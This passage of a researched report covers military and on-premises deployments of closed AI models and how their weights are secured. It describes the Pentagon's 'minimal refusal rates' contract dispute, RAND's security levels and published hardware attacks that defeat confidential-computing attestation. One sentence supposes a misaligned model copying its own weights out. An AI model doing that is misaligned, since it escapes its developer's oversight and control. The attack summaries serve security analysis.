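- **Microsoft's GPT-4 service.** Chappell described the isolation of the network and the decision not to train on users' data. He called the model "GPT-4-based" or words to that effect, which doesn't settle whether Microsoft or OpenAI had fine-tuned it.
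- **ChatGPT Gov.** OpenAI listed GPT-4o, its flagship model at the time, and mentioned no special version of it.
- **ChatGPT Mil.** OpenAI refers to a custom version of ChatGPT with safeguards "at the model and platform level". The features that the Department of War lists, such as chat, files and projects, belong to the application. Neither has disclosed whether the weights differ from those of a commercial model.
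- **Gemini for Government.** Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, calls it the department's "special version of Gemini". The Department of War says that it retrieves documents to help answer a question and draws on Google Search. Those are tools around a model, and the search function would not work on an air-gapped network. Whether Google also changed the weights is not disclosed.
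- **Grok for Government.** Users can choose between automatic, fast and expert levels of reasoning, which are settings. Whether the weights differ is again not disclosed.

OpenAI said in February that its classified deployment did not give the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It contrasted this with other developers, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings on Claude Gov lend this contrast some support, although OpenAI was describing a competitor and nobody outside the company has checked its own safeguards. Its promise also leaves room for a model that has safety training but refuses far less than the public version of ChatGPT.

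### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

How much less often government models refuse requests became a matter of dispute in September 2026, when The Intercept published part of a contract document between OpenAI and the Pentagon. Its article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, was based on files it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The document, labelled P00003, was an updated version of the prototype contract that OpenAI had received in 2025. It required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

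OpenAI denied ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

There were reasons to doubt that the text with the clause was a draft. The Intercept had requested only final, executed contracts and had told the Pentagon to exclude drafts. None of the files it received were marked as drafts. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. When The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the text was the signed and executed version, the lawyer said it was.

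The lawyer withdrew this confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the department needed more time to look into the matter. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, then told The Intercept that "wires crossing" might explain the release. He thought the document might be a draft but wasn't sure. He promised a full account of how officials came to release it, but later stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

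Much of this is not in dispute. By OpenAI's own account, the department proposed the clause, so the military did ask for models that rarely refuse. The open question is whether OpenAI signed it. The document of 6 February is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows that OpenAI agreed to some text called P00003 and not that the clause was still in it. An official handling a records request could also plausibly have picked the wrong file. On the other hand, Bliss's denial covers only active contracts, and both the Pentagon and OpenAI could have ended the argument by releasing the executed version. Neither had done so when The Intercept published its article. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, which it disclosed.)

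Even the executed contract might not reveal much. The published text doesn't set a number for "minimal" or specify which requests would be used to measure refusals. A model that almost never refuses to summarise a classified report is quite different from one that almost never refuses to help choose targets, yet both could fit the definition. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That reading is possible, but the clause would also fit a model like Claude Gov, whose lower refusal rate Anthropic advertises. The definition also doesn't specify whether OpenAI would achieve the low rate by fine-tuning the weights or by loosening filters.

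OpenAI's classified agreement of 27 February includes the same heading about "Mission Models". The Pentagon redacted all the text beneath it, so the public can't tell what kind of model OpenAI is now supposed to deliver.

### The products and who holds their weights

The table covers the main American products and the agreements that have not yet led to a named product. "Presumably" marks an inference based on who appears to run the service.

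| Product or agreement | Host | Sensitivity level | Date | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service | Microsoft's air-gapped cloud | Top secret, subject to accreditation at launch | Live May 2024 | Presumably Microsoft |
| ChatGPT Gov | Application in the agency's Azure cloud; model in Azure OpenAI Service | Unclassified, up to Level 5 if the agency approves | January 2025 | Presumably Microsoft |
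| Claude Gov | Partner platforms, including Palantir's; Amazon's cloud for at least some uses | Classified, reportedly up to top secret | In use March 2025; announced June 2025 | Not disclosed; presumably the cloud host |
| Claude at Lawrence Livermore | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | July 2025 | Not disclosed; presumably Anthropic or a cloud partner |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Not disclosed | Level 5 | December 2025 | Not disclosed |
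| OpenAI's classified deployment | A cloud; provider not disclosed | Classified; level not disclosed in February | Agreed February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Agreements with eight companies | Not disclosed | Levels 6 and 7 | May 2026 | Not disclosed |
| GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise | OpenAI's commercial service | Unclassified, with FedRAMP authorisation | August 2026 | Presumably OpenAI or a cloud partner |
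| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Government cloud; provider not disclosed | Level 5 | August 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Not disclosed | Level 5 | August 2026 | Not disclosed |

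## Protecting weights outside the developer's own network

A developer that gives another organisation a copy of its weights has to rely on that organisation's guards, staff and computers to protect it. The copy may be safer there than on the developer's own servers, but it gives thieves another target. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND identified 38 methods of stealing weights, including looking for "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data".

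### Who might take the weights

The most capable thief would be a hostile state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and access their government has built up over decades. If a partner holds the same weights with weaker defences, such a state could steal them from the partner instead of attacking the developer.

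States and criminals can also work through insiders. RAND asked its experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method against a technology company with only basic security. For bribing or otherwise recruiting an employee, their estimates averaged roughly 60–80% for a capable criminal group and over 80% for a top-priority operation by a leading state. These estimates don't apply to a weapons laboratory, which vets its staff far more carefully than such a company, but a developer can't choose or dismiss the host's employees.

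An administrator might also lose the weights through carelessness, for instance by copying the file to another server during a test and forgetting about the copy. Developers have had similar problems. One of the SL5 Task Force's leaders said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Weights in transit to a customer are exposed for a shorter time, but outside any secure building. A thief could take the drive, copy and return it, or replace the file with an altered one. Theft would harm OpenAI most, while the laboratory would suffer most from an altered model that gave subtly wrong answers about a warhead.

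Thiergart and colleagues also count the model as a possible insider, because a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) might try to copy its own weights out. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat, though they expect the defences against state attackers to help.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

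- **Level 1: amateurs.** The developer encrypts the weights, keeps them mainly with ordinary cloud providers and logs access to them.
- **Level 2: professional hackers making a moderate effort.** The developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and checks its network for stray copies.
- **Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.** Staff can use the weights only through interfaces that make the file hard to copy. At most 20 people can make a full copy, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.
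- **Level 4: most operations by leading intelligence agencies.** The weights are on physically separate machines, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them. The security team has about 100 people.
- **Level 5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.** The weights are on a completely isolated network behind armed guards, nobody works on the system alone, and the protection is equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence.

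The limits on outgoing data work because weights files are so large. In one of RAND's examples for level 3, a server can send out 400 kilobytes (KB) per hour. Leaking a one-terabyte model through that connection would take:

1,000,000,000 KB ÷ 400 KB per hour = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years

A thief could shorten the transfer time by taking a compressed copy. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the time, and models still work fairly well that way. RAND also warns that a quarter of a model might be enough to be dangerous. The theft would still take about 36 years. But a network limit doesn't stop someone who can plug in a portable drive, so the site also has to control physical media.

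The levels are expert judgments, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it, and the SL5 Task Force wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029.

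### Applying the levels to a customer's copy

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect weights, including on-premises deployment by a separate organisation. However, its measures barely allow for such deployment. Level 3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and level 4 bars any third party from accessing the weights or the protected machines.

RAND's solution at level 5 is a sealed device, similar to the modules banks use to store cryptographic keys. A customer could run the model on the device, but it would have no function to output the weights. RAND expected developers to use such devices for both on-premises deployments and their own services, but knew of none that existed.

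If Los Alamos administrators can read the o3 weights, the arrangement breaks RAND's rule on third parties, however well the laboratory is guarded. This reading may be too literal, because RAND wrote its measures for developers protecting their own systems. One could instead treat the laboratory as an extension of the developer's network and ask whether it meets the other requirements. It would probably do well on isolation, guarding and vetting, since RAND modelled parts of its upper levels on government practice. For example, RAND recommends that people with direct access to weights at level 4 go through a programme comparable to the one the US military uses to check the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

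Venado would do worse on restrictions to the software it runs. RAND recommends that machines holding weights run as little code as possible and not share hardware with less secure uses. Thiergart and colleagues go further by banning interactive programming and allowing only tested, cryptographically signed code in Weight Enclaves, their term for the isolated areas where machines have direct access to the weights. Supercomputers, by contrast, are built for scientists to run their own code. Los Alamos could keep o3 on a separate section of Venado, but hasn't said whether it does.

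The SL5 draft covers networks for developing, training and internally using a model, and isn't a standard for customers. It sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, each with its own vetting and monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, and they aren't sure it would be enough. A government laboratory might be an attractive host because it already has actual government clearances.

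### From export to disposal

Public accounts of o3 at Los Alamos describe the delivery of the model weights but little else about how they were handled. One has to infer what probably happened at the other steps from RAND's advice and the usual U.S. rules for classified computers.

First, someone at OpenAI makes a full copy of the weights. RAND's rule about approval by several people would apply here, but OpenAI hasn't said who approved the copy. The laboratory has no control over this step. It could ask OpenAI for a hash, a short string of characters that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. Computing the hash again on arrival would reveal tampering in transit, but not a problem that existed before the export.

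OpenAI presumably then encrypted the copy and sent the key separately, though no public account mentions encryption. Without the key, a stolen drive would be useless. RAND recommends at least 256-bit encryption from level 2 upwards, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try.

The weights were carried to Los Alamos by hand. Vox reports that armed security accompanied them, but not who employed the guards. The SL5 draft, published ten months later, similarly requires encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing connection. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

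When OpenAI's equipment arrives, the laboratory has to protect itself from it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, and cites a press report that the Stuxnet worm got into Iran's nuclear facilities through hacked suppliers. At a weapons laboratory, guards check visitors and their devices, and the rules normally require staff to register and scan a drive before connecting it to a classified machine. Presumably Los Alamos did this with OpenAI's drives. A scan can find ordinary malicious software, but it can't show whether the model will give a harmful answer to some rare question.

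Staff then load the weights onto the computer, decrypting them at this point or each time the model starts. If Venado's move to the classified network finished only in August 2025, o3 may have spent up to three months before then on a less isolated machine. The laboratory also receives the software that runs the model, which can reveal how OpenAI designed it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this kind of knowledge, some of which a person could pass on in a brief conversation.

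Administrator access is probably the greatest risk, and it lasts much longer than the delivery. The laboratory's administrators have government clearances and work on an isolated network, where the usual rules forbid bringing in or removing a drive without permission. Theft also carries serious criminal penalties under the Atomic Energy Act, for nuclear weapons data, and under federal trade secret law, which would cover OpenAI's weights.

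But these controls mainly keep information inside the laboratory. They don't necessarily stop an administrator from copying the weights to another classified machine, which might break OpenAI's terms without breaking any security rule. To prevent that, the laboratory could require two people to approve any operation on the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. It could also encrypt the weights and restrict the key to a few people. Neither measure is documented for o3.

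Backups can create overlooked copies of a model's weights. Computing centres routinely back up their data, and a backup tape may outlast the original file by years. Los Alamos has little reason to back up o3's weights, since OpenAI could supply them again, so the simplest precaution would be to exclude them. No public information shows whether the laboratory did so.

Los Alamos may retire its Venado supercomputer between 2027 and 2029, since Venado opened in April 2024 and Vox reports that the laboratory's supercomputers now last about three to five years. Laboratories normally destroy storage devices from classified machines, which would also destroy any weights still on them. If OpenAI wanted o3 deleted earlier, it could ask to send a cleared employee to watch the deletion.

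The drives that carried the weights probably can't go back to OpenAI if staff connected them to a classified computer. Under the usual rules, a writable drive becomes classified at the level of the machine it was connected to, and an ordinary OpenAI office may not store it. However, security officers may release a drive if hardware prevented the computer from writing to it. Staff could also keep the original drive unclassified by first copying the file to an unclassified machine, then using a second drive to move it to the classified computer. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said what happened to the original drives.

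OpenAI loses little if the drives stay at the laboratory, because it has the original weights and only needs to know that nobody can misuse the copy. But if the laboratory trained o3 further on classified data, the new weights could contain some of that data and would themselves be classified. OpenAI could not then take the modified model back to its own network, even to check how it behaved.

### Is a government site safe enough?

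Los Alamos has lost track of classified media before. In 2000, two hard drives with nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault there and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2004, the laboratory halted much of its work because classified disks seemed to be missing, but investigators later concluded that the inventory was wrong and the disks had never existed. In 2006, police searching a trailer home found classified documents that a contractor's employee had taken from the laboratory, some of them on a portable drive.

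All three incidents happened before Triad National Security took over the laboratory in 2018, and the rules on portable media became stricter after them. They still matter because a laboratory must know which disks exist to assure a developer that it has destroyed every copy of its model. Portable drives also store much more data than they did in 2006, so one drive can now hold an entire model.

The intrusion at NNSA in July 2025 is weaker evidence. Hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into many organisations, including NNSA. The Energy Department said it was minimally affected, and there were no reports that the hackers reached classified information. The attack shows that a nuclear weapons agency can have the same software flaws as other organisations, but an isolated machine like Venado isn't exposed to them in the same way.

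The closest precedent may be the loss of the CIA's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017. RAND cites it as an example of a breach at a well-defended organisation. Like model weights, the tools were valuable files that could not be recalled once they were public. The CIA protected them with an isolated network, security clearances and the threat of prison, but a jury later convicted a former CIA programmer who, according to prosecutors, had used administrator privileges to copy the files from a backup.

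In June 2026 the Associated Press reported that, according to an unnamed US official, Anthropic had tested its Mythos model with US intelligence agencies and the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. An attacker who finds a weakness may still need to get onto the network or past other defences before taking anything.

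Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The agency declined to comment. Warner's claim was secondhand, while the official was anonymous but drew a more careful distinction, so the official's version seems safer to rely on. Neither Warner nor the official named the systems, and there is no sign that Venado was one of them.

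Even the cautious account of the test weakens the claim that a classified network is safe because it is classified. The test also suggests that the risk is growing. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Mythos was good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models for security work. If they are right, a hostile state could get similar help from another model. However, the agencies ran the test to find weaknesses before an enemy did, and they can now fix them.

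No site is completely safe, so a developer deciding whether to supply a laboratory has to ask how much the extra copy adds to the risk it already takes. Its own copies may well be easier to reach, because it has to serve customers over the internet. RAND did not think standard products and practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Suppose, purely for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of taking the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of taking them from the laboratory, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then:

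1 − (0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06, or 6%

The laboratory's copy raises the risk from 5% to about 6%. Under these assumptions, a developer might reasonably accept the increase for an important customer. It would be harder to accept if the model's theft could be catastrophic or if the laboratory's security were worse than assumed.

A thief would also gain less from o3's weights now than in May 2025, because OpenAI has since released much stronger models. A laboratory that receives each new model as it appears would not have this protection.

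### Copies in less protected hands

The risk rises quickly when a developer supplies many recipients. If 100 organisations each had a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one would lose them is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed to use it only for research. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta had checked who the applicants were, but it couldn't control what approved researchers did with the weights on their own computers.

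In January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The leaked version was a compressed copy of an older model, which shows that RAND's concern about compressed weights was realistic. Mensch also said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. A watermark may help a developer trace a leak and could deter an employee who knows about it, but it cannot recover the weights.

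Neither group of recipients worked under controls close to those at a weapons laboratory, so the leaks are poor evidence about Los Alamos. They better illustrate what happens when a developer relies on an application form or a customer agreement. In both cases, one person was able to make the weights public without getting past guards or breaking encryption.

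## Hardware that hides the weights from the machine's owner

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer protect its model's weights without relying on a customer's promises. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs involved, calls theft by the infrastructure's owner the biggest risk for a company that supplies a model. NVIDIA's approach keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a part of the machine that the owner can't inspect. Google now sells a product that partly matches the sealed device in RAND's security level 5.

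### How the method works

The protected part of the machine is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On a server, it is usually a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and the physical machine's operating system can read all its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the operating system never has. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Large models run mainly on GPUs, so NVIDIA extended the protection to its H100 and later to its Blackwell GPUs.

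NVIDIA has published a reference design for putting closed models on customers' premises. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers them, and the encrypted file can sit on the customer's own disks.
2. The customer starts the machine. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The GPU produces a signed report of its own. These reports are the attestation.
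3. A key service compares the reports with a list of hardware and software that the developer has approved. If anyone has changed the software in the virtual machine, the hash is different and the service refuses to release the key.
4. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the confidential virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs. The connections between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another, carry only encrypted data.
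6. The customer's staff send prompts and receive answers, and the developer sees neither.

Dell, which builds servers for this purpose, says that models stay encrypted "all the way from system memory to GPU memory". The weights are encrypted during that transfer, but *CloakLM* explains that they are unencrypted once in GPU memory, where the GPU only controls which programs may read them. This is because the GPU reads the weights every time it produces a piece of text, and decrypting them each time would be far too slow. The weakness is limited because the memory is inside the same sealed package as the GPU, where it is hard to attach a probe.

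Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the developer has no access to the customer's systems or logs, and the customer has no access to unencrypted weights, keys or "model internals". The customer can still switch the machine off or refuse to start it, because the design protects secrets but does not guarantee availability.

The customer also has to accept a program that its own staff can't examine while it runs. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a developer who supplies malicious software, and NVIDIA suggests that cautious customers may want a source code review or an outside audit first. At a classified site, the isolated network would also make it hard for a malicious program to send anything out.

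Anthropic has studied the same approach, but as research, not as an offer to install Claude in customers' buildings. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for such systems, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as a way to protect both the company's weights and its users' data. Because the same mechanism protects both, a thief who defeats it may get the weights and the data together. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post that cites the Anthropic paper, presents the shared protection as a strength, since a thief who wants the weights has to defeat the same protections that guard users' queries.

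### Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced in April 2025 that the service would offer Gemini. According to *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (SiliconANGLE, 2025), the air-gapped form became generally available on 27 August, a day before Los Alamos announced that o3 was running on Venado. A form that stays connected to the internet was then in preview. Google supplies the hardware for the air-gapped form, while customers of the connected form use their own, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026).

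Google has published more about how the connected form protects the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that confidential virtual machines and remote attestation protect "model weights and prompt data in use". The customer buys one particular Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, gives Google the server's identification numbers, and waits for a Google technician to install the software. The server must stay connected to the internet so that Google can keep checking what it is running. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. This presumably lets Google stop the model at any time, even though the customer owns the server.

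One such server is big enough for a large model. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them have:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The hypothetical one-terabyte Los Alamos model would just fit, with little room left for conversations. But Google's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash for this server, a 2025 model from its smaller, faster line. At the launch in August 2025, Google also listed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro for the platform. In April 2026, Sambi announced that the latest Flash models were available in preview on newer Blackwell GPUs.

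For the air-gapped form, Google surveys the site, then a hardware company ships complete racks to the customer. Staff download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and check its hash. Google's launch announcement says the platform supports confidential computing on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. But Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* doesn't mention attestation, or how an isolated machine would get the key to Gemini's weights. Google probably uses a variant of the method above, though it describes the connected form much more explicitly.

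Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced that the air-gapped platform was approved for secret and top-secret work by the intelligence agencies and for top-secret work by the Defense Department. In May 2025, Palmer (2025) announced a further authorisation at Impact Level 6, which covers secret military data. These approvals don't automatically extend to Gemini. The Level 6 authorisation, for example, covers only the individual services listed in Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Shirodkar wrote that Gemini was available on the authorised product, which implies, but doesn't state, that agencies could use it for classified work.

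The Pentagon seems to have been slow to adopt Gemini for classified work. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* (2026) cites a report that Google was still negotiating with the department over deploying Gemini in classified settings, which would involve adding racks of GPUs to Google Distributed Cloud. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google was offering defence and intelligence users a way to search local text, audio and video with Gemini.

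### Customers outside government

Google's first named customers included three Singaporean government agencies and two companies, the Japanese telecoms operator KDDI and the African technology firm Liquid C2. One of the agencies, the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, helped plan the air-gapped product and test its deployment, and intended to use Gemini for national security. Most of these customers described what they expected from Gemini, but the chief executive of Samsung SDS, a South Korean IT company, said in Sambi's announcement that running Gemini locally had "significantly improved our global manufacturing". He didn't say whether his company used the connected or the air-gapped form.

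In July 2026 Google extended the product to Indian companies and public bodies, according to The New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026). TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* describes how Airtel, a private telecoms company, runs Google's air-gapped platform for defence and government customers, with its own staff on site. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists SpaceXAI and Dell as also using the same technology to protect weights on customers' premises.

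The smallest version comes from Cirrascale, a San Diego cloud company that began offering Gemini on a single eight-GPU server in April 2026. In VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, not Google. He called the model "full blown Gemini" but didn't specify a version. The server can be installed in the customer's building. Driggers expected buyers to include banks and large research institutions.

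Private organisations, not only national laboratories, can therefore have a closed model's weights on their premises. Google's published requirements for the connected version cover the hardware, the internet connection and the installation, but don't include a facility clearance. The developer can be less selective about customers because the hardware is meant to stop them from reading the weights.

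### Releasing a key without a network

An isolated machine can't contact Google, so something inside the building has to check the attestation and release the key. Fortanix, whose software is part of NVIDIA's reference design, sells its key store as a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for holding keys) that can be installed on the customer's premises. Google Cloud includes a hardware security module in the standard configuration of its air-gapped racks. It could hold the keys to Gemini, but it could equally be there to protect the customer's own data.

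The protection then depends on who administers the key service. Someone who can edit the list of approved software could add a program that writes the weights to a disk, and the service would release the key to that program. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers its design doesn't cover. A developer could reduce the risk by delivering a module that accepts only changes the developer has signed.

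The other difficulty is revoking trust or access promptly at an air-gapped site. If researchers find a flaw in a processor's firmware, the developer can remove that version from the approved list, and the change will take effect at once at a connected site. An air-gapped site will go on using the old list until somebody brings in a new one. The developer also can't stop an isolated model by withholding a heartbeat. It could issue keys that expire, but the machine would need a clock that its owner can't turn back.

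Driggers described a more physical approach, in which the model exists only in memory that empties when the power goes off. He said a server that detects tampering shuts down and won't work again until it has gone back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. For customers who never allow an outside connection, Cirrascale replaces the whole server when a new version of Gemini comes out. Some of this is hard to reconcile with Google's documentation, in which what looks like a very similar machine needs a constant connection and has disks for the virtual machines' data. Perhaps an encrypted copy stays on disk and only the readable copy is lost. VentureBeat's article doesn't explain how a disconnected server gets its key after a power cut.

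### Attacks by someone who can open the case

VentureBeat's article also claims that physical possession of the server gives no access to the model, which is hard to believe given three attacks published in 2025. TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap all extracted secrets from protected processors by tampering with the memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that in the first two, the attacker removes a memory module and puts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the module and its slot.

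TEE.fail exploits memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted result, as long as the encryption key stays the same. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either a 0 or a 1 to one address, and the encrypted versions are X and Y. An attacker who sees X, Y, Y, X on the wires knows, without decrypting anything, that the first and last values were the same and the middle two were both the other value. By watching a program use a secret key, the attacker can collect enough of these patterns to work out the key. Battering RAM instead makes several memory addresses lead to the same physical location, and uses the overlap to access protected data.

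The most damaging secret to lose is the key a processor uses to sign its attestation. *πCreds* (2026) describes extracting this key as practical and says it "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". With the signing key, a customer could load a program that copies the weights and then sign a false report that the machine is running the approved software. The developer's service would release the decryption key, and the customer could decrypt the weights stored on its own disk. The GPU would be little help, even if it worked perfectly, because its protection "depends on a trusted CPU-side root" (*When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026).

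WireTap, which *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites, used an interposer against the server version of SGX, an older Intel technology. Google's connected form of Gemini relies on SGX for attestation. Google knows the identity of each customer's server, so it could reject a false report from an unregistered machine, but that wouldn't stop a customer from attacking the registered one. There is no public report of anyone stealing a commercial model's weights this way, and Google may have countermeasures that it hasn't described.

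A repair will require new chips because, according to *TEE Anchor*, manufacturers would have to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write, but the company discontinued it, partly because it was slow. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Manufacturers generally don't promise to prevent physical attacks.

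This exclusion is easier to accept in a cloud data centre, where the customer has no physical access to the machine. On the customer's own premises, the person with the strongest motive to open the machine may also have access to the room. Some researchers want to supplement attestation with evidence about the machine's surroundings. *Proof of Cloud* concerns ways to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation vouch for the hardware. Both approaches still require the developer to trust whoever guards the building.

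How much the hardware helps therefore depends on the customer. At a guarded laboratory, it helps a lot against a lone administrator, who could no longer copy the weights with a simple command and would have to fit an interposer to a server without colleagues noticing. It helps much less if the whole organisation wants the weights, since its staff can take the server apart at leisure.

Some attacks don't require opening the case. *Proof of Cloud* also cites Heckler (2024), which broke into confidential virtual machines by sending them malicious interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to deal with another. The software that runs the host machine can send these. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, notes that flaws in the underlying processors need prompt firmware and microcode updates. Air-gapped sites are likely to get those updates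 late.

### Speed and suitable machines

Speed is a smaller problem than security. *πCreds* reports that the slowdown comes mostly from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, and that many language-model workloads are barely affected. This makes sense because the machine loads the large weights file only once, and the prompts and answers that follow are much smaller. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes throughput as close to normal "under the right workload conditions". Tasks that repeatedly move large amounts of data on and off the GPU would slow down more.

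The hardware requirement is more restrictive. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) explains that the H100's protection works only if the host processor also has a TEE, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Venado uses NVIDIA's Grace processors, which have neither, so OpenAI probably couldn't have used this method to hide o3's weights from the administrators at Los Alamos. A laboratory that wants a protected model may have to buy new servers, even if it already owns many GPUs.

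### Hosting a model is not the same as studying it

Hardware that stops the owner from stealing the model also prevents access to its activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next while the model works on an answer. Researchers record activations to find out what a model is representing internally, and sometimes change them to see how the answer changes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists activations among the data that the hardware shields, along with prompts, answers and weights.

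Suppose a researcher owns such a machine and wants to know whether the model recognises when someone is testing it. She adds a few lines to the software to save the activations to a file. This changes the software's hash, so the attestation no longer matches the approved list, the key service does not release the key, and the weights stay encrypted. If she instead leaves the software unchanged and attaches an external debugger, the hardware blocks it, because NVIDIA designed it to guard against standard debugging tools.

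Changing the model is just as difficult. To fine-tune it, or to remove its refusals and test what it can then do, the researcher would have to write to weights she can't read. The developer could build these functions into the approved software. NVIDIA's description of Gemini on Blackwell mentions customers' fine-tuning data, so a developer can evidently let customers fine-tune a model without showing them the weights. *AI Security Priorities* notes that fine-tuning would need the same protection as ordinary use. But the software would support only the operations the developer chose in advance, and research often involves trying something nobody planned for.

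Having the machine therefore doesn't guarantee white-box access, the ability to inspect and modify a model's weights and internal activity. The table compares a protected machine with the two alternatives, assuming that the protection works and that no contract restricts the holder of a readable copy.

| What the user can do | Developer's API | Protected machine on the user's premises | Readable copy of the weights |
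|---|---|---|---|
| Keep prompts from the developer | Only as far as the contract provides | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same version of the model | Until the developer retires it | Probably, while the keys remain valid | Yes |
| Go on using the model if the developer objects | No | Not if it needs the developer's heartbeat; perhaps if air-gapped | Yes |
| Record or change activations | Only through functions the developer provides | Only through functions the developer approved | Yes |
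| Retrain the model or remove refusals | Only through functions the developer provides | Only through functions the developer approved | Yes |

The first two rows are still useful to a researcher. A group with a protected machine could try secret test questions without the developer learning them, and could repeat an experiment months later on exactly the same model. Both are hard to arrange through an API. But these experiments study only the model's answers, so the group would have bought an eight-GPU server for work it could mostly have done over the internet.

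## Licences, ownership and liability

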